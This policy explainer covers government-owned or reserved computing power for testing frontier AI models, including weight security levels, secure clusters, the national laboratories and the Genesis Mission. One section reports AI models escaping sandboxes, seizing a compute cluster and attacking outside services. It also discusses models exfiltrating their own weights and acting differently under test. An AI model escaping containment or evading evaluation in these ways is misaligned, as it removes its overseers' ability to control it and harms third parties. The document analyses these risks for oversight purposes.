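# Government-controlled computing power for AI testing and research

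## What government-controlled computing power is

Government-controlled computing power is computing power for artificial intelligence whose use a government can direct, either because it owns the machines or because it has a firm contractual right to capacity on someone else's. Advocates want it mainly for testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and for research that universities and public bodies could not otherwise afford. Opponents mostly accept those aims but doubt that a government needs its own machines when it can rent them or test models on their developers' systems.

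### Compute, weights and access

People in the field call computing power "compute" and use the word loosely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, it can mean the chips alone, the chips with the software and infrastructure that keep them running, or a number of calculations. So analysts measure compute in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). The chips are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many simple calculations at once.

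A modern AI model is a network of connected points, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model makes fewer mistakes. Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers use their own machines and others rent them.

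Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per question than training it. Reasoning models have narrowed the gap somewhat, because they use more compute to write out intermediate steps before answering. Most testing is inference. The tester gives a finished model questions or tasks, records its responses, and repeats. Some tests also retrain the model slightly to find out whether this brings out a hidden harmful ability.

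Anyone who has a model's weights can study the model, alter it and run it on any large enough machine. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these "open-weight" models. Most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) keep the weights private and sell access through an interface. The customer sends in text, and the company runs the model on machines it controls and sends back an answer.

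*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to retrain the model on the tester's own data. With white-box access, the tester can see all the internal activity and intervene in it. Black-box testing produces false negatives because no one can try every possible prompt, so a dangerous ability may never come up. White-box attacks have uncovered behaviours that black-box testing missed entirely. But a tester who can see the internals also has a better chance of reconstructing the model or leaking information a thief would need.

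A tester can have deep access to a model without possessing it, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through a special interface, or to visitors on its premises, while keeping the weights on its own servers. How far a tester can see into a model is therefore a separate question from who controls the machine, and much of the argument over government compute depends on whether answering one also answers the other.

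### A ladder of control

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats national control over AI as a continuum, and control over a single computer also comes in degrees. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) offers a practical test, defining control as the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it and act on those decisions within local limits and policies. Four arrangements recur in the proposals, each doing worse on this test than the one before.

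The government has the most control over a machine it owns. Officials decide who uses it, for what, and in what order, and they can clear the whole machine for an emergency. But Tran (2026) observes in *Who Can Change Course?* that the owner of a facility may still depend on a supplier for software, updates, security practices and pricing. Most countries also buy their chips from abroad, so an export ban can cut off new orders.

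A weaker form of control is a guaranteed share of a machine that another public body owns. A testing office might have a right to a tenth of the hours on a national laboratory's supercomputer. The government as a whole still controls the machine, but the testing office has to use hardware chosen for other work and follow the host's security rules. How useful the share is depends on how well the guarantee holds up when the host wants those hours back.

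Reserved cloud capacity is a contract under which a commercial provider must supply a given amount of computing power for an agreed period. The customer decides what to run during that period. The provider owns the building, employs the operators and sets the price at renewal, by which time the customer may find it hard to leave. According to Tran, moving can involve rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing the services that handle identity and monitoring, and retraining staff. A government can therefore be legally free to change supplier but unable in practice to do so without interrupting the service.

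Donated credits give a government the least control. A company gives a public programme free computing time and decides the amount, the end date and the conditions. Strictly, this doesn't meet the definition above, because the government has no firm right to any computing time once the credits run out. Credits can support good research, but a government that counts them as its own capacity could lose that capacity if the company declines to renew them.

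Access to a developer's interface is not on the ladder because it is not compute. The customer buys answers from one particular model and cannot use the machine behind it to run another program, load another model or change the rules of use. These limits mattered in July 2026, after autonomous AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its engineers wanted an AI model to go through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first tried leading models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then successfully used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own infrastructure, which also kept the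 attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company.

A government tester would be in a better position than Hugging Face was, because a developer can switch off its filters for an approved evaluator, and some do supply versions of a model without refusals. But the tester would still depend on the developer's agreement, which has to be in place before the emergency.

### One test in four places

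Suppose officials have written several hundred tasks to measure whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks. They want to keep the tasks secret because the tasks are also a guide to attack, and because a model trained on leaked tasks may score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. The officials can run their test in four places.

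| Where the test runs | Who can see the questions | Who can stop the run | Who sets the price | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Officials and the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's site, with officials present | Officials, and in principle the developer | The developer | The two sides, by negotiation | The developer |
| Rented cloud | Officials, and in principle the cloud provider | Officials or the provider | The provider, by contract | Officials, on the provider's machines |
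| Government machine | Officials | Officials | The government's budget, subject to suppliers' prices | Officials |

Questions sent through the developer's interface reach the developer in plain text. A contract can forbid the company to store them, but Trask and colleagues note that officials then have to trust that none accidentally end up in a later training run. The developer also sets the price. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, listed prices in a comparison of models, including $4.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The developer also decides how much time evaluators get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude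 Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

Testers can get much deeper access by visiting the developer's site, and the weights stay where they are. The developer still runs the computer, though, and Trask and colleagues write that a computer's operator can in theory look at any data on it, or run a different program from the one the user asked for and return false results. Officials in the room make both less likely, but they can't rule out either by watching a screen. Such a visit has no list price, but the developer has to supply machine time and staff to supervise, so its willingness to spend presumably limits how long the test can go on.

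In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing would take place in classified environments. A classified environment restricts who has access, but it does not by itself determine how much control the government has over the computing power, because it can run on a company's hardware as well as on a government's.

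Rented cloud computing works well for testing models whose weights are public. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on GPUs in a commercial cloud, and some of the tests it used were unpublished. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have picked them to produce that gap. Officials got this independent result without owning any chips. They could not have done the same with a closed model unless its developer had given them a copy, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a test.

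Historically, either the evaluator had to share its questions or the developer had to share its model's weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Their team at Google DeepMind tried to avoid both with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that the cloud provider cannot read, and issue a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending in its questions or weights. In the pilot, evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the weights.

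This is real progress. In 2024, Anthropic and the British government's testing body tried the method only with GPT-2, an obsolete public model, and five rows of public data. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) describes a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit behind the enclave's software, that covers tests in which national security requires secrecy. Still, the pilot used Flash Lite, a light model from an older generation. The protection also fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, and Google was both the cloud provider and the developer in this pilot, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip manufacturers. An enclave also doesn't prevent interruption, because whoever launches it and pays for it can turn it off.

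On a government machine, officials can keep their questions private, and no company can stop a run partway through. But buying the computer doesn't give a government access to closed models or secure their weights. The government can run a closed model there only if the developer agrees to send it or the law requires the developer to. If it accepts a frontier model's weights, it must then protect them from foreign intelligence services.

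### What the machine is for

Testing, the example so far, is one of three purposes for which governments might want compute. People who agree about one purpose can disagree sharply about another.

Testing measures what a particular model can do or tends to do. It needs enough compute to run the largest models many times, often at short notice and in secret. Research is broader and less urgent. Safety researchers study how models work internally or retrain them to find out which safeguards hold, while other scientists use AI to study proteins or the climate. Governments usually support this work by pooling publicly funded capacity for broad access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and Europe's EuroHPC as examples. A race buildout is compute that a government acquires or sponsors to train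 the most capable model before a rival does. It requires far more chips than an ordinary test, but they may be exactly the same type, so critics worry that a machine bought for testing could be used for a race buildout.

The value of government-controlled computing power depends on which danger turns out to be the main one. In a misalignment future, the main danger is AI acting against its makers' intentions. In a misuse future, it is people using AI to do harm, and in a rivalry future, it is competition between states. A no-regret policy is no worse than doing nothing in any of these futures. A low-regret policy may involve some waste, but it never falls far behind the best option in any of them.

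People disagree about how much compute a government should control, how firmly, and for which of the three purposes. Some advocates want a secure cluster built for officials to test frontier models. Others would rather use the national laboratories, which already run large supercomputers and do classified work. A third group cares less about official testing than about giving researchers compute they could not buy, and wants a public resource for that. Sceptics would have the government rent what it needs and test models on the developers' own systems.

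## The case for a secure government cluster to test frontier models

Advocates of a secure cluster want a few hundred GPUs, a small number by industry standards, in a building that a foreign intelligence service could not get into. Government testers could keep a copy of a company's model there and examine it freely. Their argument has four premises.

1. Some tests need a model's weights, because a tester who can only ask questions may miss what the model hides.
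2. Some tests use secrets, such as details of nuclear weapon design, that officials cannot send to a company.
3. The most capable states will try to steal a frontier model's weights from whoever holds them, so a government that keeps them on an ordinary machine invites theft.
4. A machine that could withstand those states takes years to plan and build.

If all of this is true, the government needs a small, very secure cluster and has to start work on it before anyone knows how dangerous the models will be.

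### The CAISI+ memo

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes this argument and includes a budget. The federation wants to expand CAISI into a body called CAISI+, which would test models for catastrophic risks, give the President rapid assessments in an emergency, and research how to make AI reliable and secure. At the time, CAISI had about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget.

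The core of CAISI+'s computing power would be an air-gapped facility, with no network connection to the outside world. It would be built to SL-5, the top level on a scale of security for model weights. Less sensitive tests would run on a second pool of machines at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which would also lend CAISI+ classified machines until the core was ready.

The memo suggests that the secure cluster would need only 128 to 512 state-of-the-art GPUs, or 16 to 64 servers at the usual eight GPUs each. The federation describes this as orders of magnitude smaller than a training cluster. That is true compared with xAI's Colossus cluster, which had 200,000 GPUs, but the upper figure of 512 is about a thirtieth of the 16,000 GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

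The memo gives no calculation for this range. It credits unnamed "other researchers", who hypothesised a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster" of that size. The name closely matches the title of a 2024 piece by the researcher Lennart Heim, *A Trusted AI Compute Cluster for AI Verification and Evaluation*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adapted its diagram of a secure cluster from the same piece. Heim is therefore the probable source, and the range is a researcher's hypothesis from 2024. A cluster of that size may or may not be enough for today's models.

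Setting up CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it $67 million to $155 million a year. These sums cover the whole institute, including 80 to 150 technical staff. An estimate by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, is a better guide to the price of the cluster. According to IFP, RAND estimated that a secure data centre for running finished models would cost $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for an enterprise-scale version. The proof of concept fits easily within the memo's budget. Even the cheapest enterprise-scale version would cost slightly more than the most the federation allows for setting up the entire institute, so the plan is affordable only if the core stays small.

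The schedule is harder to believe. The Federation of American Scientists wanted security research and procurement to begin within six months, construction to start between months 12 and 18, and CAISI+ to reach full capacity after month 18, by early 2027. That leaves perhaps half a year to build the facility, even though its long lead time is one of the main reasons for starting early. The federation acknowledges that if the facility is late or proves infeasible, CAISI+ could not host model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit what it could test.

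### What SL-5 demands

Few people dispute that states would want to steal frontier weights. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts highly capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to any data centre that trains frontier models. People disagree about how much protection is possible, and most of that discussion starts from a scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

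The scale ranks defences by the attackers they can probably stop. SL-1 stops amateurs, SL-2 professionals making a moderate effort, SL-3 criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL-4 most standard operations by the leading intelligence agencies. RAND defines SL-5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit industry task force, compares such an operation to a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

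To reach SL-5, an operator stores the weights on a completely isolated network. Guards supervise everyone who enters, and staff routinely inspect every device. The operator writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable supplier, and applies the same standard to hardware. Protection has to match what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL-4 and two at SL-3. If a critical machine breaks, technicians are not allowed to connect an outside device to find the fault, even if the machine stays out of service longer.

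At SL-4, RAND also introduces a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Frontier models take up terabytes, while a tester's results may be a few pages of scores. Over a single outgoing line of one megabit per second, the results would get through almost at once, but a thief would need about three months to copy one terabyte. The roughly 30 experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The experts also disagreed about the top of the scale in general, with views ranging from the belief that SL-3 measures would stop any attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation.

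IFP says no commercial AI data centre is close to SL-5, though this claim doesn't cover classified government sites. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the data centres companies are now building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL-5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. The task force behind the draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

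RAND has since become more optimistic about at least one kind of facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for an SL-5 site that engineers could build today with proven technology. The design relies on strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let information through in only one direction. The site would run only finished models, with little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND concedes that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

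Thiergart and colleagues are less satisfied with the chips now on sale. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the AI chip depends on the server's main processor to isolate its memory and check its code, and manufacturers don't claim to protect their chips against physical attack. The two assessments can both be right, because the draft standard covers training and research as well as running finished models, and so requires more of a chip than RAND's design does. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is not yet based on a working site.

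The sources agree on the need to start early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buildings, hardware and trained organisations cannot reach SL-5 on short notice. IAPS adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the outset, and sometimes impossible to add later. These points support designing a secure site now, but they don't settle its size or who should own it.

### IFP's prototype

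IFP recommended a similar machine in 2026, mainly for a different purpose. It worries most that a US company will train a model that can automate AI research, and that a foreign state will steal the weights and use the model to build successors. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidelines that would help companies reach SL-4 or SL-5. The Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND would then prototype a cluster at one of those levels for sensitive government work.

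Besides testing, the cluster would give companies a place to move their most sensitive weights if the danger of theft became acute. Later versions could run models that find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. IFP accepts SL-4 security, so the whole project does not depend on reaching a higher level that nobody has yet demonstrated.

AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers could donate the hardware for the pilot, which would save money and time. But a testing body would look less independent if its hardware came from the companies whose models it tests. IFP also wants this cluster kept separate from any "verifiable" data centre, one whose activities a foreign government could check under an international agreement, because some of the devices used for checking would give spies, insiders and even the models inside more to attack.

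### What the 2026 executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

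The order does not specify where the tests run. It mentions neither model weights nor computing power for testing, and "access" could mean anything from an interface to a full copy of the model. Whatever access a developer gives, the government must protect the model's confidentiality and guard against theft by insiders. The order also bars interpreting its testing provisions as authority for a compulsory licence.

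The order is a mixed result for advocates of a secure cluster. The NSA now has classified tests to run, which makes the problem of secret questions more pressing. But the order covers only cyber abilities, not biological or nuclear ones, and doesn't require anyone to build a cluster. Thirty days is also short for testing at an air-gapped site, though it is several times the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Couriers would have to bring the weights in on encrypted drives, and security staff would have to approve the testers' software. These steps could take up much of the month if the two sides hadn't agreed on procedures in advance.

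It may also be possible to run secret tests without a new building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. It proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff. These facilities may fall well short of SL-5, so they would be better suited to testing models on classified questions than to storing frontier weights long term.

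### Which tests need the weights

In its CAISI+ memo, the Federation of American Scientists writes that certain evaluations require full access to a model's weights, and that this "requires hosting the model". The memo treats access and hosting as one requirement, but some tests that need access to the inside of a model don't need a government machine. Many other tests don't need the weights.

| Test | What the tester needs | Must the weights be on a government machine? |
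|---|---|---|
| Unclassified questions and tasks | An interface, ideally with the safety filters off | No |
| Slight retraining to bring out a hidden ability | Grey-box access | No, if the developer lets testers retrain the model through an interface |
| Reading internal activity for signs of deception | White-box access | No, if testers trust tools that run on the developer's servers |
| Questions that contain state secrets | A machine cleared for those secrets; black-box access may be enough | Yes, unless the developer has hardware with the same clearance |

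When officials test a model on a developer's servers, they have to trust whoever operates the machine. Ammann and Dalrymple add in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that without deeper access, an evaluator cannot be confident that the developer left the model unchanged after the test. Officials who hosted their own copy would know exactly what they had tested, but not whether the company later released the same model. Ammann and Dalrymple propose building verification into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests that such chips could let outside auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights.

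A private copy would also suit white-box work, which is exploratory. A researcher looks inside the model, finds something odd, writes a new tool to investigate, and may repeat this many times a day. On a company's servers, someone at the company may have to approve every step.

But high security would also slow the work. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability research and retraining inside sealed "weight enclaves", which run only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. RAND's design, the one engineers could build today, has fixed software. Both restrictions suit a standard set of test questions much better than open-ended research on a model's internals. Researchers could avoid some delay by developing their tools on open-weight models elsewhere and bringing in only finished code. Even so, an SL-5 cluster would be least convenient for the research that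 advocates cite to justify hosting weights.

The need to keep some test questions secret is a better reason for a government cluster. If officials cannot let a test of nuclear weapons knowledge leave a classified system, they have to bring the model to that system, where they may only need to run it and read its answers. The main alternative is classified testing on a company's own hardware, which CAISI's 2026 agreements with three developers may allow.

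### Whether developers would hand over weights

US law does not give CAISI a general power to demand a model's weights, and the 2026 order relies on voluntary access. The Federation of American Scientists asked the White House to study whether the government needs new legal authority to obtain access for safety tests. A cluster built before that question is answered might have only open-weight models to test, which don't need SL-5 protection.

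Developers have good reason to hesitate, because a new copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft. RAND warns that comprehensive security around one copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists. This limits what the government can offer in return, since an SL-5 cluster would protect the government's copy but not the one on the company's weaker servers. For ordinary testing, then, the cluster can at best avoid adding much to the risk of theft. It would reduce the risk only in the emergency that IFP describes, and only if the company also removed or locked away its other copies.

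The government can vet staff through its security clearance system, which companies lack. Thiergart and colleagues describe their own vetting scheme as the closest that private companies can feasibly get to government clearances, and they are unsure whether it is enough for SL-5. A company that fears foreign spies among its employees might consider a government site safer than its own.

Encryption could make developers more willing to put their models on a government cluster. NVIDIA has published a design for running a model in a secure enclave on a customer's own machines, with the developer keeping exclusive control of the weights. NVIDIA is describing its own product, but Anthropic, a leading developer, also describes encrypted processing as one component of its effort to protect its models' weights. On a government cluster, such a system would help with classified questions but not with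 white-box research, because testers couldn't examine the weights. Developers are therefore more likely to agree to a cluster for secret tests than to one that gives officials access to the weights.

### Whether government ownership brings containment

Advocates gained another argument in the summer of 2026. In July, according to IFP, multiple instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a software enclosure meant to confine them. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own models for similar incidents and found three. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has also reported incidents from its own runs, though these were less elaborate.

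IFP concludes that a secure cluster would let evaluators test future models with less risk of escape. This is reasonable for an air-gapped machine, where a model that broke out of its sandbox would still have no connection to outside networks. If it tried to copy its own weights out, it would face the same limit on outgoing data as a human thief. IFP is particularly worried about models copying themselves out, because if a model ran on servers it had rented itself, there might be no single organisation able to shut it down. In July, OpenAI could still restrict its models because they were on its own machines.

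A test cluster contains models because it is isolated, not because the government owns it. UK AISI is a government body, and models it was testing still got out. A company could build its own air-gapped test site. RAND notes that companies usually need their models online to serve customers, which limits how far they can isolate them, but that limit needn't apply to a separate machine used only for tests.

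Isolation also has limits. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and they expect defences against states to cover much of the danger. But their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, and they acknowledge that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to smuggle data out. An air gap also makes some tests less realistic. A model being tested on its ability to attack computer networks can attack only simulated ones, and it may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

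A government cluster would also protect only the tests run on it. OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own training and internal testing, before any release. The cluster would not have stopped them unless OpenAI had moved that work onto it.

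## The case for using the national laboratories

The Department of Energy could host some of these tests without waiting for a new building. Its 17 national laboratories, including the three that work on nuclear weapons, already run very large computers, closed networks and a clearance system for staff. The CAISI+ memo gives them only a supporting role. A simpler plan would give government testers a permanent share of the laboratories' computers instead of building a new cluster.

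### What the laboratories have that companies lack

The plan makes most sense for nuclear weapons. Specialists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia can judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct and how much time it would save a bomb-maker, which staff at an AI company can't easily do. The three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile. They can keep the test questions, the correct answers and the people who mark the test inside one classified system. A company could get hardware cleared for the same secrets, but it would still have to borrow the specialists.

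The laboratories also house the department's El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, which came second, third and fourth in the November 2026 ranking of the world's supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. That ranking measures the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need for simulations, but AI models mostly use much lower precision. At lower precision, slides in Idaho National Laboratory's *About the Genesis Mission* put the department's total at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or four thousand billion billion operations a second. Lux, the department's newest AI machine, could supply about 1% of that at its peak, so the total very probably includes machines that the department has announced but not yet switched on.

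Companies own far more computing power than the national laboratories. IFP notes that industry has put over $100 billion into new AI data centres, and suggests that the department might do better coordinating than leading. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the department's AI programme, has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing. But if the government only wants to test models, it doesn't need as much computing power as the companies that train them.

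### Who gets time on the machines

The department allocates machine time in node-hours. A node-hour is one hour's use of one server, or node. Researchers compete for this time through several programmes, each with its own judges.

INCITE, which awards time on the department's leading open supercomputers, accepts only unclassified work and seeks large projects that need a great deal of computing. Panels of scientists review the proposals over four months, staff at each computing centre check that the software will run well at scale, and a committee makes the final choice. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* reported 108 proposals for 2024, requesting more than 103.5 million node-hours in total.

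The Department of Energy's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC)* describes a second programme, which offered an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora for 2025–26. The directors of the computing centres also award some computing time. On Summit, Frontier's predecessor, the director's programme had about 10% of the hours, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Getting Started*. NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility* gives the same share for the director of the centre at Berkeley. Officials in the department's Office of Science choose the projects there that serve its research mission.

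These ways of allocating computing time don't suit urgent testing. INCITE's review alone takes about four times as long as the 30 days of early access that the 2026 executive order allows. Scientific peer review would also be a poor way to judge a test whose questions are secret. A director can presumably act faster, but the tester then depends on that director's priorities. The sensible remedy is a standing allocation that the testing office could use whenever a model arrived, without applying each time.

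### The Genesis Mission

Any such share would have to fit around the department's main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, whose central aim is to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on November 24, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and places it in a race for technological dominance. The department has since set a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

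The order requires the Energy Secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform, which will link the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing to federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Scientists would train models on the data, then use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to propose hypotheses and run experiments. The Secretary had 90 days to identify the available computing resources and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one problem. The department has since unveiled the platform and drawn up 26 challenges, which range from fusion energy and water forecasting to tracking nuclear materials.

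Little in this plan concerns the safety of frontier models. The order calls for protecting data and vetting users, but it doesn't mention testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. However, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* promises a system that can host "frontier-scale" models and work in open, restricted and classified environments. If the team delivers this, a testing office could use the same software.

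The money is harder to pin down, because several kinds of contribution appear under the Genesis name:

| Contribution | Amount | Is it new public money? |
|---|---|---|
| Awards announced in December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly not |
| Call for research teams, March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly not |
| 2025 budget law, civilian and NNSA work | $265 million | Yes; it pays for part of the awards above |
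| Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Unclear |
| Contributions from industry partners | $2.5 billion | No; computing time, access to models and other help |

IFP traces most of the award money to the department's regular annual budget. Even if the whole $265 million from the budget law had gone into the two rounds of awards, more than half of their $613 million would have come from elsewhere. Glenn Lockwood, who follows the programme on his website, notes that the December package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme much older than Genesis, and understands that the March money came out of other offices' research budgets. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Both could be partly right, since an office can relabel a project without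 taking money from anyone. But neither account suggests a large new budget from which testing could easily get a share.

The $5 billion figure comes from a White House announcement, which Burt reported in July in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). "Commitments" can include money that agencies already had. Much of the industry total is donated, and the total includes $40 million in cloud and AI credits from Microsoft over three years.

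The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, which would have supported Genesis and built more AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work. Until December 11, the Department of Energy is running on the previous year's funding levels.

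### Lux

Lux is the programme's first machine, and the department publishes enough about it to work out what a share would be worth. It opened to scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in mid-November 2026. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs it for the department, lists more than 4,000 AMD GPUs in more than 500 servers. The chipmaker AMD paid part of the cost.

The centre expects to supply 3.5 million node-hours a year, equivalent to about 400 servers running continuously. Half of that time goes to Genesis projects, and the centre sells the other half to public and private partners at the department's standard rate. AMD will use some of the paid time for its own development work and offer some to new partners.

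The smallest purchase on Lux is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 servers, or 320 GPUs, for the whole period. The CAISI+ memo proposed a cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs, so the minimum purchase would give a testing office a machine of roughly that size. A cluster in the memo's range would use between 4% and 16% of Lux's yearly hours.

A share of a large machine also has an advantage over a small dedicated one, because testing comes in bursts. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and officials want answers quickly. A dedicated cluster of 40 servers would be partly idle between releases and too small when a new model came out. With a share of Lux equal to 40 servers, the buyer could use six months' allowance in 18 days by running 400 servers. Each Lux server also has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte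 per weight.

The drawback is security. Lux follows what the department calls Moderate controls, which allow work with export-controlled data, and the centre plans to add a stricter version for some military technology and for health records. These controls are much weaker than those of a classified system, let alone SL-5. Officials could use Lux to test open-weight models with unclassified questions but not with secret nuclear ones, and it would be a poor place to keep a copy of a company's frontier weights. The best argument for using the laboratories concerns classified work, but the computing time for sale is on an unclassified machine.

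Neither the executive order nor the Oak Ridge centre's published allocation of Lux's hours reserves any time for testing frontier models. AMD has named three Genesis projects with time on Lux, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. One designs fusion plants, another builds models for materials and manufacturing, and the third forecasts river flows. The 2026 executive order on frontier models assigned other agencies to set up its cyber tests.

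Other machines will follow, though most are at least a year away:

| Machine | Laboratory | Planned hardware | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | About 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Announced |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Announced |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X GPUs | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin platform | Full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028 |

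TechRadar describes Lux as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live, so the two Argonne machines had presumably not opened by mid-November. Solstice, which NVIDIA announced in 2025 as a machine with 100,000 GPUs, would change the scale of the department's computing. Mission is the most relevant system for secret tests because Los Alamos intends it for classified work. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* reported only that a first server would arrive that summer for trials. These dates may slip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory delivered Lux in 2026, as its *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* had promised, but TechRadar notes that the original plan was for early in the year.

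### Whether science would crowd out testing

Critics of using the laboratories can point to the demand for their machines. Gil told an audience in November that Genesis had received more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, and the first year's portfolio has 297 projects. IFP thinks even the existing 26 challenges are too many, and wants the department to choose a handful with measurable results. Testing would add to the demand on machines whose managers have to show Congress scientific progress.

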